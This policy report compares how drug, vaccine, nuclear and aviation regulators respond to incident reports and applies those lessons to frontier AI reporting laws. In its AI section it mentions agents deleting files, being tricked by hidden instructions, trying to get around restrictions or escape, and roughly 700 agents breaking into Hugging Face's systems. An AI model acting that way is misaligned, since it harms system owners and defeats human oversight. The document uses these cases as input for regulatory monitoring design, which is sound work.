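Researchers can apply several statistical methods to the same reports. In *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis and cross-database consistency assessment of resmetirom-related adverse events*, Zhong, Hou and colleagues (2026) treated a reaction to a liver drug as a robust signal only if it met the criteria of all four of their methods. This guards against quirks of one formula but not against biased reporting, because all four use the same reports. A better check is to look for the pattern in another country's database, which *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* recommends as one of the clearest ways to tell a drug's effects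 from reporting habits.

FDA staff can calculate a rate by dividing the number of reports by an estimate of how many prescriptions pharmacies have dispensed. But the count of reports is incomplete, and the estimate comes from commercial data because no source covers drug use in all American care settings. The FDA treats the result as context and follows it with a proper study where it can. Rates are easier to calculate for vaccines because health authorities know fairly well how many doses people have received. In two vaccine cases, US officials used dose counts to decide whether a small number of reports was too many.

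### RotaShield, 1999

On 31 August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials, five of 10,054 infants given a rotavirus vaccine had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with one of 4,633 given a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the package insert mentioned the condition, and the vaccine advisory committee of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked for monitoring.

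The CDC and the FDA run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports from companies, doctors and families. Between 1 September 1998 and 7 July 1999 it received 15 reports of intussusception in infants vaccinated with RotaShield, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. Eight infants needed an operation to unfold the bowel, and all 15 recovered.

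VAERS had 11 reports of intussusception that began within a week of a RotaShield dose given before June, a count that looked no higher than chance would produce. Hospital records from New York showed that, before the vaccine existed, 51 in every 100,000 infants went to hospital with intussusception each year. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and the one-week periods after those doses add up to about 29,000 years of infant life, in which about 15 cases would occur by chance.

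The CDC was worried anyway, because VAERS misses many cases and 11 reports could represent a much larger number. The timing was also suspicious, since 12 of the 15 infants fell ill between three and seven days after a dose and none in the first two days. Doctors may be more likely to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination, but that would produce reports from the first two days too.

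The reports led the CDC to examine data from two other sources. At the Kaiser health plan in northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. In Minnesota, the same rate was 292. These rates were based on very few cases. Only three vaccinated infants at Kaiser had the condition, and the age-adjusted risk in the week after a dose could have been anything from 0.7 to 50 times normal.

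CDC called none of this conclusive, but considered that the agreement between three sources raised "strong concerns". On 16 July 1999 it recommended that doctors postpone vaccination until November. Waiting would do little harm, since the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country and more data would arrive before then. In *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, CDC later described the recommendation as a response to the 15 cases. The reports clearly triggered the recommendation, although the two studies were also needed.

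Larger investigations later confirmed the suspicion. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the risk in the two weeks after a first dose at 20 to 30 times the normal level. Because the condition is rare, this meant one or two extra cases for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. Trials of about 10,000 infants were too small to detect that reliably. The manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew the vaccine on 15 October, and a week later the advisory committee voted to stop recommending it.

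The number of confirmed cases had risen from 15 to 101 by the time of the withdrawal, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. Vaccination had largely stopped in July, and the CDC found no added risk more than three weeks after a dose, so most of the new reports were probably of old cases that doctors sent in after the announcement.

The programme ended partly because most American infants with severe diarrhoea can recover with fluids given by mouth. The disease killed about 20 American children a year but an estimated 600,000 worldwide, so the same evidence might have justified continuing it in a poorer country.

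### The Johnson & Johnson pause, April 2021

The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. By 12 April, Americans had received 6.86 million doses, and VAERS had six reports of an unusual illness that combined a clot in the veins that drain the brain with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that form clots. All six were women aged 18 to 48 whose symptoms had begun 6 to 13 days after the injection, and one had died. The next day, the *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) recommended pausing use of the vaccine.

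*Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine* (Shimabukuro, 2021) showed the advisory committee how the CDC had judged whether six cases were more than chance would explain. (Janssen is the Johnson & Johnson company that made the vaccine.) Clots of this kind affect 0.5 to 2 people per 100,000 a year. Women aged 20 to 50 had received about 1.4 million doses. The vaccine had been in use for 41 days, so on average about 20 days, or 5.6% of a year, had passed since each injection. Multiplying these figures gives 0.4 to 1.6 cases expected by chance, compared with the six reported.

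That calculation has a weakness, because the CDC chose the group after seeing who was ill. The same arithmetic for all 6.86 million doses gives about 2 to 8 expected cases, so six would not be unusual.

The clots were unusual because the patients also had a shortage of platelets, so the relevant background rate was that of the two conditions together, which is far lower than the rate of clots alone. Americans had received 182 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, and VAERS had no reports of the combination after any of them. Even if the true rate had been three cases in that many doses, about the highest rate compatible with seeing none, 6.86 million doses would produce only about 0.1 cases. This comparison assumes that doctors were equally likely to report the illness after any of the vaccines, but uneven reporting could hardly explain so large a gap.

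Other evidence supported the same conclusion. All five women tested had antibodies typical of a rare reaction to the blood thinner heparin, and European doctors had described the same illness after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology.

The agencies also had reason to act quickly because doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could be dangerous for these patients. Four of the six had received it. Schuchat and Marks said a pause was important in part to let doctors learn to recognise and treat the condition.

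The pause lasted ten days. By 21 April there were 15 confirmed cases among 7.98 million doses, 13 of them in women aged 18 to 49, and three patients had died. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) gives the comparison the committee used. For every million doses given to women aged 18 to 49, the vaccine would cause about seven cases of the clotting illness and prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19. For women of 50 and over, it would cause about one case and prevent 394 deaths. On 23 April the committee voted 10–4 to resume vaccination of all adults, and the FDA added a warning. The four who voted against wanted stronger wording about the risk to younger women.

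Oliver (2021) reports 54 cases by the end of August, or 3.83 per million doses, more than four times the rate in VAERS when the pause began. In December 2021 the committee recommended that people choose the other vaccines where possible, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to people who couldn't or wouldn't have another.

VAERS reports revealed the problem when a better-designed system did not. The Vaccine Safety Datalink uses the medical records of several health-care organisations, so it has proper denominators and doesn't rely on anyone to file a report. But it covered only about 113,000 doses of the vaccine and had no cases. Even at the later rate, that many doses would produce only about 0.4 cases on average.

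### What happens to the FDA's signals

The two vaccine cases are well known because officials acted. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), a study in the medical journal BMJ, examined how often the FDA acts on a signal. It covered every signal from the agency's main drug database that the FDA published from 2008 to 2019, and what the agency had done about each by December 2021. For the signals from 2014 and 2015, the researchers also searched for published research and for public assessments from Sentinel, the FDA's system for studying drug safety with insurance claims and health records.

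The FDA had finished evaluating 413 of the 603 signals (68.5%), and 322 of those evaluations (78%) led to regulatory action. The action was nearly always a change to the drug's label, which the FDA can order. There were 319 label changes and 59 public communications about a risk, and some signals led to both.

The 78% success rate applies to signals that FDA staff already considered worth publishing. The agency received well over ten million drug reports in those years, so only a tiny share of reports contributed to a signal. Some of the label changes might have happened without any reports, for instance because a foreign regulator had already acted.

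The researchers often found no supporting evidence for the FDA's actions. The FDA had resolved 76 of the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. The researchers found relevant published studies for 57 of these, and at least one study supported what the FDA had done in only 17. Sentinel had relevant assessments for four signals, and none supported the FDA's action.

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* offers two possible explanations. The FDA may be acting on unpublished evidence, such as companies' trial data and the full text of reports, or it may be acting on thin evidence, in which case it should investigate more thoroughly before changing a label. Commentators on the study, quoted by HCPLive, asked for "radical transparency" about the evidence behind such decisions.

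The study can't separate the two explanations, and both are probably true of some signals. A lack of published support is also weaker evidence against the FDA than it seems, because the harms are often rare and a study too small to detect a harm will not support a warning about it. This would have happened with the Vaccine Safety Datalink in April 2021. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 drug safety signals from 1986 to 2019, only 2.9% of which rested on epidemiological data. The standard of proof should also depend on the action. A label warning does little harm compared with a withdrawal, although a label full of doubtful warnings makes the serious ones easier to miss.

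The study used the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), whose contents the FDA moved into the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) in March 2026. AEMS is also due to take in consumer complaints and whistleblowers' submissions. Combining reports on all the agency's products should make it easier to notice a harm that involves more than one kind of product. It also makes the choice of comparison group more important, because a drug's proportional reporting ratio would change if "all other reports" included those about medical devices and food.

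### Counting AI failures without a denominator

The nearest thing AI has to a database like AEMS is a set of public collections, mostly of news stories. The largest and best known is probably the AI Incident Database, which the engineer Sean McGregor began work on in 2018 after seeing how aviation and nuclear power collect reports of their failures. McGregor (2026) reports in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the database has helped reveal some patterns, including the "industrial scale" of fraud using deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people.

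He had mainly hoped that companies and governments would contribute incidents, but he admits that after eight years they mostly have not. One reason is the legal risk of keeping a frank record, which grew in March 2026 when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction. Companies do keep complaints, bug reports and records of flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". Drug companies face lawsuits too, but the law requires them to report. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define kinds of AI incident and create a path towards federal reporting.

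A researcher could calculate proportional reporting ratios from a public AI database to see, for example, whether one chatbot appears unusually often in stories about self-harm. But the results would be severely distorted, because journalists write more about famous companies and subjects already in the news. Many stories also don't establish which version of a model was involved. A rise in reported incidents could mean that AI is getting more dangerous, that more people use it, or that more reporters cover it.

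Denominators are a particular problem for harms that are common without AI. Suppose 100 million Americans use a chatbot. At the general US suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, about 14,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A few dozen reported cases therefore can't show whether the chatbot raises the rate. An individual case can still be strong evidence if the transcript shows the chatbot encouraging the suicide, and a transcript records much more than most drug reports do.

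Developers have the denominators that the public lacks, because they know how many conversations and agent sessions each model has handled. They can also search the logs for failures without waiting for complaints. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure measures how many users are in distress, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT made them better or worse. To learn that, OpenAI would have to compare similar users who had different versions of the model, or none.

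Logs are also much more sensitive than reports. Suppose that an AI agent deletes files it shouldn't once in every million sessions, that users run 100 million sessions a month, and that they report one deletion in 20. That makes about 100 deletions and five reports a month. If an update doubles the failure rate, reports rise to about ten, but ten or more would occur by chance in roughly one month in 30 even at the old rate. Deletions in the developer's logs would rise from 100 to 200, which is hard to mistake for chance. A regulator that receives only complaints would need several months to become confident that the failure rate had risen, while the developer could establish it in days.

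Counting can therefore work for failures that happen at least hundreds of times a year and resemble each other, such as invented legal citations, damaging actions by coding agents, successful attempts to trick an agent with hidden instructions, and dangerous medical advice. It can't work for events that may happen once in several years or never, such as the theft of a model's weights, help with a biological weapon, or an attack on another company's systems. The roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on related models and exchanged messages, so they count as one event, not 700 independent reports.

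Officials don't need statistics to establish the cause of these rare failures, because an AI agent inside a stranger's computer system, like the combination of clots and low platelets, almost never occurs unless something has gone wrong. It is harder to judge how serious the event was, and for that officials need the kind of analysis the NRC does.

The minor failures that come before a major one may be common enough to count. A developer might see thousands of attempts by agents to get around a restriction for every agent that escapes. If it reported those attempts each month, along with the number of agent sessions for each model, a regulator could see the rate rise after a new release, before any agent escaped. California's law requires neither figure, and an incident report can comply with it without stating how widely people used the model.

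## Responses fixed in advance

Once officials have judged how serious an event was, or found a pattern in many reports, a regulator can leave the response to whoever is in charge at the time. Alternatively, it can fix the response in advance, through written rules that require a specific action when a report meets a stated test.

Rules that fix a regulator's response in advance come in two forms. An outcome rule fixes what the regulator does. For example, if a nuclear plant receives one Yellow finding, the NRC carries out a particular inspection there. A decision rule fixes only which question officials must answer, who answers it and by when. It leaves the response open, but it prevents a report from being ignored because nobody had to form a view on it. An outcome rule may constrain the regulator less if officials need a lot of judgement to decide whether an event has met its test.

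### Choosing an inspection team

The NRC's first fixed response to a serious event at a US nuclear plant is to decide, under Management Directive 8.3, whether to send one of three kinds of inspection team. A special inspection team is the smallest and usually comes from the regional office. An augmented inspection team adds specialists from elsewhere in the agency. An incident investigation team, which is very rare, is made up as far as possible of people who have had no significant part in licensing or inspecting the plant.

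The plant's telephone call usually starts the process. Resident inspectors collect the facts, and risk analysts can produce a first estimate of the event's conditional core damage probability within four to eight hours of receiving them, according to the NRC procedure for following up events. Analysts don't make an estimate for every event. NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023) lists eight grounds for making one, including operation outside the plant's design basis, the loss of a safety function, repeated failures of safety equipment and concerns about how the operators performed.

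The recommended response then depends on this probability. Below one in a million, the NRC normally sends nobody extra. From 1 in 100,000 upwards, the regional office must promptly bring in headquarters. The options become stronger as the probability rises, up to an incident investigation team in the top band, which starts at 1 in 1,000. The 1994 loss of cooling water at Wolf Creek, at 3 in 1,000, would fall in that band. The options for neighbouring bands overlap so that managers can allow for uncertainty in the estimate.

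Some events qualify regardless of the calculated result. Managers must consider an incident investigation team if the plant declared a site area emergency (the second most serious of four emergency classes), exceeded a safety limit, or had an event that nobody understands well enough. They must consider a special inspection if poor operation left the plant in an unanalysed condition that the risk models can't reasonably assess. These rules partly answer the objection that a model includes only the accidents its builders thought of.

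Management Directive 8.3 contains a decision rule, but these criteria use the word "consider", so an official may look at a high number and send a smaller team than the bands suggest. The official can't delay the decision, however. NRC's *Change Notice 23-036* (2023) introduced a seven-day limit for completing the evaluation, and after an audit by its inspector general the agency also agreed to publish the decisions that contain nothing sensitive. The NRC reissued the chapter in May 2025, so some details may have changed.

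### The Action Matrix

An inspection team finds out what happened. The NRC decides what to do about the company that runs the plant under a separate system, the Reactor Oversight Process, which began in April 2000.

The system replaced one that relied on judgement. After Three Mile Island the NRC graded each plant's performance every 12 to 24 months, and from the late 1980s its senior managers also kept a "Watch List" of plants that worried them. NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2024) describes how regional administrators could override the managers' decisions, sometimes against the plant's own data. A plant on the list usually had to shut down for one or two years, which could cost $250 million to $500 million. By the late 1990s the industry, the public and members of Congress complained that the NRC's decisions were subjective and unpredictable, and that its regional offices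 treated similar problems differently. The demand for fixed responses came largely from the industry, whose trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposed the bands of performance, separated by thresholds, that became the columns of the present system.

The system has two kinds of input. One is inspection findings, with their colours from Green up to Red. The other is performance indicators, figures that each plant sends in every quarter, which use the same colours. One indicator counts unplanned reactor trips per 7,000 hours of operation, and it turns White above three, Yellow above six and Red above 25. The NRC combines the inputs in a table called the Action Matrix. These are its columns in NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026):

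| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green inputs, or White findings that the plant identified itself | Routine inspections |
| 2 | Any other White input | A supplemental inspection of how the plant analysed and fixed the problem |
| 3 | One Yellow input | A larger supplemental inspection, with the NRC's own check of how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow inputs, or one Red | The broadest inspection, including the plant's safety culture, and a letter recording the improvements the company has promised |
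| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will operate safely | An order to shut down |

Columns 2 and 3 are clear outcome rules, because a colour triggers the inspection. Column 4 mixes the two forms. The inspection and a confirmatory action letter are compulsory, but officials need only consider the stronger measures, from a demand for information to an order closing the plant. In Column 5 the shutdown order is compulsory, but the test for entering the column is almost entirely a matter of judgement, because someone must first decide that the company is unfit to run the reactor.

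Officials can respond more or less strongly than the matrix prescribes, but the agency's executive director has to approve each departure and tell the commissioners. The matrix also does not limit the NRC's powers under the Atomic Energy Act.

An event report can move a plant to another column only if inspectors find that the company did something wrong and the NRC then gives that failing a colour. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* lists seven events from 2010 to 2012 with a calculated risk of at least 1 in 10,000. Five led to findings above Green, two of them Red. The other two, at Byron and River Bend, led to none, although River Bend's calculated risk was 3 in 10,000. The matrix is meant to correct badly run plants, but a plant can also come close to an accident through bad luck or a design weakness that nobody had noticed.

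### Arkansas Nuclear One, 2013–2018

On 31 March 2013, workers at Arkansas Nuclear One were moving the stator, a generator part weighing about 500 tons, out of the Unit 1 turbine building when the temporary crane lifting it collapsed. The falling stator killed one worker and injured eight others. Unit 1, which was shut down for refuelling, lost its outside power, and Unit 2, which was running at full power, shut down automatically.

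The NRC sent an augmented inspection team. In March 2014 the agency issued preliminary findings of Red for Unit 1 and Yellow for Unit 2. The company, Entergy, submitted further analysis, and in June the NRC settled on Yellow for both. With one Yellow finding each, the two reactors went into Column 3, whereas one Red finding would have put Unit 1 directly into Column 4.

The accident also exposed a second problem when water from a broken fire main leaked into a building that was supposed to keep floods out. Later checks found many defective seals and barriers. The NRC issued another Yellow finding in January 2015, which gave both reactors two Yellow inputs and moved them to Column 4. The broad inspection followed in early 2016. In June 2016 the NRC sent a confirmatory action letter listing what Entergy had promised to do, and inspectors checked the items over two years. Both reactors returned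 to Column 1 in June 2018.

The NRC never ordered either reactor to close, so the optional measures in Column 4 stayed unused. The compulsory ones still kept the plant under close inspection for more than three years, without anyone having to justify continuing each year. But the system was slow to start because the column depended on the final colour, which came almost 15 months after the accident. The NRC had acted quickly only under Management Directive 8.3, which doesn't require a finding of fault first.

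### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

The NRC rewrote the entry tests for Columns 2, 3 and 4 in May 2026 (NRC, *Change Notice 26-022*, 2026). Previously, three White inputs in the same area of safety put a plant in Column 3, and a plant that stayed there too long moved to Column 4. Now a plant can stay in Column 2 with any number of White inputs. Column 4 still has "Repetitive" in its title, but its test no longer mentions repetition. A company whose plant spends three years in Column 3 "may" be invited to meet the commissioners.

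This makes the matrix less sensitive to an accumulation of moderate problems. The weakness dates back to 1999, when the commissioners approved the original design and told staff to stop looking for a way to add up the risk of many minor problems, but it now extends one colour higher. As a partial substitute, the NRC identifies a theme when inspectors record at least 20 findings a year that involve human performance, or 12 that involve the way a plant finds and fixes its own problems. If a theme persists, the NRC can ask for an outside assessment of the plant's safety culture, though these steps are mostly requests.

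The other main change is that a White finding no longer moves a plant out of Column 1 if the plant identified the problem itself, and inspectors review the company's own analysis as part of their routine work. In 1999 the commissioners had asked staff to make sure the new system didn't discourage plants from looking for their own faults. The change resembles the FAA's policy of not taking enforcement action when a company discloses its own violation, and it should reduce the regulatory consequences of an honest search. It also gives companies a reason to argue that they found a fault first, and in some cases it will be unclear who did.

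The NRC has also reduced its inspection effort. NRC's *Followup of Events and Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019) budgeted 65 hours a year for following up events at a plant with one reactor and 80 hours at a plant with two. The 2025 edition budgets 45 and 55. NRC's *Change Notice 25-029* (2025) also set the minimum number of reviews to zero, on the ground that inspectors do them whenever an event requires one. Inspectors must still review every licensee event report.

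The cut of about 38% in routine inspection is larger. The staff paper behind it, NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), puts the existing programme at 2,012 hours a year for a typical two-reactor site, so about 1,250 would remain. The staff argued that plants had improved much faster than inspection had shrunk. Since 2000 the yearly number of precursors had fallen by about 60%. Reactor trips had roughly halved, and findings above Green were about 70% less frequent after 2015 than before.

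That is good evidence that plants are safer than in 2000, but it doesn't show that they would be equally safe with fewer inspections. The staff paper says that inspection hours and performance can't be exactly correlated. It also says that every indicator above Green in the past ten years involved a disturbance at the plant, and that inspectors will continue to examine these disturbances individually. But a hidden fault that inspectors miss never enters the matrix, so with fewer inspections the same written thresholds may lead to fewer responses.

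### Label orders at the FDA

Until 2007 the FDA couldn't order a company to change the label of an approved drug. It could negotiate, or threaten to withdraw the approval, which was too drastic for most arguments about wording. In 2000 a large trial found more heart attacks among patients taking the painkiller Vioxx than among those taking an older drug. The label didn't include the result until April 2002, and the manufacturer, Merck, withdrew Vioxx in 2004.

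The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 set a timetable for label changes:

1. When the FDA learns of new safety information that it believes belongs on the label, it must promptly notify the company.
2. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it thinks none is needed.
3. If the FDA disagrees with the response, the two sides have up to 30 days for discussions, unless the agency extends them.
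4. Within 15 days of the end of the discussions, the FDA may order the change.
5. The company then has 15 days to submit the new label, or five days to appeal.

A dispute should therefore take about 90 days instead of two years. A company that disobeys can't lawfully ship the drug and faces fines of up to $10 million in a single proceeding. The rule sets deadlines, but they begin only after the FDA decides that the information belongs on the label.

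The law is much looser about the period before that, when staff are still evaluating a signal. The 2007 Act requires the FDA to publish its quarterly list of signals. It also required staff to screen the report database every two weeks, until Congress changed this to regular screening in 2016. Neither version sets a deadline for finishing an evaluation. Nearly a third of the signals in the BMJ study were still unresolved in December 2021, when even the newest was about two years old. In 2015 the US Government Accountability Office concluded that the FDA lacked reliable data for overseeing its own handling of such safety issues.

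Publishing the list puts some pressure on the agency, because doctors, journalists and researchers can see which signals remain open. The BMJ study was possible only because the list was public.

The Act also lets the FDA require a company to carry out further studies of an approved drug if the agency first finds that adverse event reports and its own surveillance system won't be enough to answer a safety question. The company must then submit a timetable and report its progress. In April 2011 the FDA required new trials from the makers of long-acting beta-agonists, a class of asthma drug that carried the agency's strongest warning. An earlier trial had linked one of the drugs to deaths from asthma, and the FDA wanted to know whether the danger remained when patients also took an inhaled steroid. The new trials found no significant increase in serious asthma events, and in December 2017,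 more than six years after requiring them, the FDA removed the warning from products that combine the two drugs.

### Airworthiness directives and the Boeing 787

Under 14 CFR 39.5, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds that a product, such as an aircraft or engine, has an unsafe condition and that the condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. EU law uses nearly the same test.

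Under the rule, the FAA issues a directive once it has made both findings, but the directive can require anything from repeated inspections to a ban on flying. The FAA also has to decide what counts as unsafe, and the risk calculations described earlier inform that decision but don't determine it.

The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. This process can take many months. If the danger is too urgent to wait, US administrative law lets the agency skip the comments for good cause. In the most urgent cases, the FAA sends operators an emergency directive, which they must obey as soon as they receive it.

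On 7 January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at Boston airport. Four days later the FAA announced a review of the aircraft's critical systems but let it keep flying. On 16 January the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 over Japan, and the crew landed early and evacuated the passengers. Both airlines stopped flying their 787s. Later the same day, US time, the FAA issued an emergency directive that barred US operators from flying the aircraft until they had modified the battery system, or taken other action, using an FAA-approved method. No approved method existed, so the directive grounded the fleet.

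The second failure was evidence for the other half of the legal test. One burning battery might have been a single bad unit, but two failures on different aircraft within ten days strongly suggested a design problem. Boeing had estimated during certification that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, and the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the expected number of events would have been at most 0.01, and the chance of two or more at most about 1 in 20,000.

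The directive applied directly only to the six US-registered 787s, all belonging to United Airlines. But international rules make the country that approved a design responsible for passing on safety information about it, and authorities elsewhere quickly followed the FAA. About 50 aircraft were grounded until late April, when the FAA approved a battery redesign with better insulation between cells and a steel box that vents smoke outside the aircraft.

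The FAA could act in January 2013, when nobody knew why the batteries had failed, because its test requires only that a condition be unsafe and shared. In its final report on the Boston fire, in late 2014, the National Transportation Safety Board traced the fire to a short circuit inside one cell but couldn't establish for certain what had caused the short.

The grounding is better evidence that the legal test works than that reporting duties do. Firefighters attended the first event and passengers left by emergency slides in the second, so the FAA would have learned of both without mandatory reports. The test also doesn't guarantee a sufficient response. The FAA issued an emergency directive within nine days of the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, but the directive required only flight manual changes, and a second aircraft crashed four months later.

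### From one plant to all of them

An airworthiness directive applies to every aircraft of a design at once, and a drug label applies to every pack of a medicine. Nuclear regulators have a harder task because American reactors differ even when the same company designed them, so a fault at one plant may not exist at another.

The NRC's usual tools differ in how much they require. An information notice describes a problem and requires nothing. A bulletin requires written answers from every plant that might share the problem. Only an order or a new regulation can compel the plants to act on it. Four of the seven high-risk events of 2010 to 2012 led to a total of five information notices and one bulletin. The bulletin followed an event at Byron, where one of the three phases of the outside power supply failed. The plant's protective equipment didn't detect the failure, so operators had to connect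 the emergency supply themselves. The finding system was of little use in that case because the weakness lay in the design. About six months later, the NRC issued Bulletin 2012-01, asking the other plants whether they had the same weakness.

In early 2001, during a shutdown of Unit 3 at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the operator found leaks in several of the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel and hold the control rod mechanisms. Engineers knew that such nozzles could crack lengthwise, which would cause a leak but probably not a sudden break. In two of the leaking nozzles, however, the cracks ran about 165 degrees around the nozzle. If such a crack had grown much further, pressure could have blown the nozzle out of the lid, and the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole. The operator described the cracks in a licensee event report.

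The NRC sent other plants an information notice in April 2001 and issued Bulletin 2001-01 in August. The bulletin gave every operator of a pressurised-water reactor, the type used at Oconee, 30 days to describe its nozzles and its plans for inspecting them. The NRC ranked the plants by the age and operating temperature of their reactor lids relative to Oconee 3. Operators of the plants most at risk had to say whether they would inspect by the end of the year and, if not, justify the delay.

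Most of the high-risk plants agreed to inspect, but some, including Davis-Besse in Ohio, argued for more time. In 2002 Davis-Besse turned out to have a badly corroded lid. The NRC issued two more bulletins that year. In February 2003 it ordered every plant of this type to inspect on a schedule based on the plant's level of risk, and it later moved the requirement into its regulations.

The NRC took two years to issue a binding order after the cracks were found, while the FAA grounded the 787 in less than ten days. Some of that gap is reasonable, because cracks grow more slowly than a battery fire and the 787s were nearly identical, while the reactor lids varied in age and temperature. But part of it comes from the rules. The FAA's test leads directly to a binding directive, whereas an NRC bulletin leads to letters from plant operators, which someone must read before deciding whether to go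 further.

### Licences and approvals

Each of these responses depends on a permission that the regulator has granted and can change or take away.

| Response | What the rules fix | Legal power behind it |
|---|---|---|
| NRC special inspection or larger team | A decision within seven days | Licence holders must admit NRC inspectors |
| NRC supplemental inspection | The inspection itself, after a White, Yellow or Red input | The same duty to admit inspectors |
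| NRC confirmatory action letter | The letter, in Column 4 | The company's own agreement, with an order available if it fails to comply |
| NRC bulletin | Written answers by a set date | A condition in every reactor licence, 10 CFR 50.54(f) |
| NRC order | A shutdown order, in Column 5 only | Power to modify, suspend or revoke the licence |
| FDA label order | Notice to the company and a timetable | The drug's approval, since a company in breach can't lawfully ship the product |
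| FAA airworthiness directive | A directive, once the FAA has made both findings | Power to set safety rules for every aircraft built to an approved design, the type certificate |

The NRC's power over licences influences operators even when the regulator doesn't use it. Entergy kept the promises it made in a letter that was not itself an order, knowing that the NRC could impose the same terms on its licence. The condition behind bulletins similarly requires operators to answer questions so that the NRC can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke their licences. An operator that replies carelessly therefore puts its licence at risk.

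Licensing also lets a regulator write its responses in advance, because it has a description of each design or plant it has approved and a list of who holds the approvals. Frontier AI developers do not need a licence for their models in the EU or in the US states that have passed frontier AI laws, so an authority that receives their reports cannot threaten to revoke one.

### The case for discretion

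Regulators have good reasons not to fix every response in advance, and one is the risk of false alarms. Suppose that one alarming report in 20 reflects a real design fault. A rule that grounded the fleet after every such report would be wrong 19 times for each time it was right, and passengers and airlines would soon press for its repeal. The asthma warning, for example, was a precaution that regulators removed after better evidence became available. Besides costing money, an unnecessary precaution can cause harm, since stopping and restarting a reactor carries some risk and patients who stop taking a useful drug may be harmed.

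This is a strong argument against automatic shutdowns but a weak one against automatic inspections. If the same 20 reports each led to an inspection, the 19 unnecessary ones would take some hundreds of hours of staff time, and the twentieth would find the fault. The Action Matrix broadly follows this logic, fixing the less burdensome responses by colour and leaving the more burdensome ones to officials.

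The other main worry is that companies will manage the number and neglect the plant. A company has little reason to dispute a White or Yellow classification if nothing depends on it, but at Arkansas Nuclear One the difference between Red and Yellow decided which column Unit 1 entered. Entergy's extra analysis may well have been correct, but the arrangement rewards companies for spending money on calculations. When the NRC was developing its indicators, some in the industry also feared that counting manual reactor trips would make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor in trouble.

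Several NRC rules are meant to make such manoeuvres harder. If an indicator turns White and then recovers before inspectors arrive, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the same colour, which stays open until the inspection is complete. A finding counts from the start of the quarter in which inspectors first presented it to the plant, however long the dispute over its colour lasts. In the manual's example, a plant has one Yellow finding that closes in the middle of the first quarter. In March inspectors present a new problem, which becomes a final Yellow finding months later. Both count from 1 January, so the plant enters Column 4 even though the first finding closed before the NRC settled the second.

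Discretion also fails, and its failures are harder to see. Under the Watch List, a regional administrator could spare a plant without anyone outside the agency knowing why. The present rules still depend on judgement, since inspectors must decide whether a problem is worth recording. The number of Green findings varied widely between the NRC's regions, with the gap peaking in 2013. After the agency retrained its inspectors in 2015, the number of findings they identified fell much more steeply than the number revealed by equipment failures. The inspectors had probably raised their threshold for recording a problem, since the plants are unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time.

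Decision rules are a compromise between the two. An official who must decide within seven days, and whose reasons the agency will publish, can still dismiss a false alarm. A company can't avoid that decision by staying just below a number, because the official may consider other evidence. Later reviewers can check the official's answer. The rules are weak without a deadline, as with the FDA's evaluations, where leaving a signal open never counts as a decision.

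Regulators can set even severe responses in advance if they can describe the dangerous condition precisely. When a typical US reactor loses both of its emergency diesel generators, operators have two hours under its Technical Specifications to restore one. If they can't, they must start shutting the reactor down without waiting for a decision from the NRC.

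## What happens after a frontier AI report arrives

No frontier AI law now in force makes a developer stop using a model once an incident passes a set limit, and none gives officials a deadline for responding to a report. The response depends on which office receives the report, what that office may order, and whether it chooses to act. In 2026, authorities in California, Brussels, Washington and Canberra responded to incidents at the same few companies, but they had very different powers.

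### California

Developers report to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), whose cybersecurity centre runs a confidential online portal. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the portal takes incident reports and large developers' summaries of risk from internal use, which are due every three months unless a developer chooses another reasonable schedule.

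The law requires little of the office after that. It must review developers' incident reports and, from 1 January 2027, publish an anonymised summary of them every year, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). The summary goes to the Legislature, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 53 does not let the office demand documents, inspect a developer or order it to fix anything.

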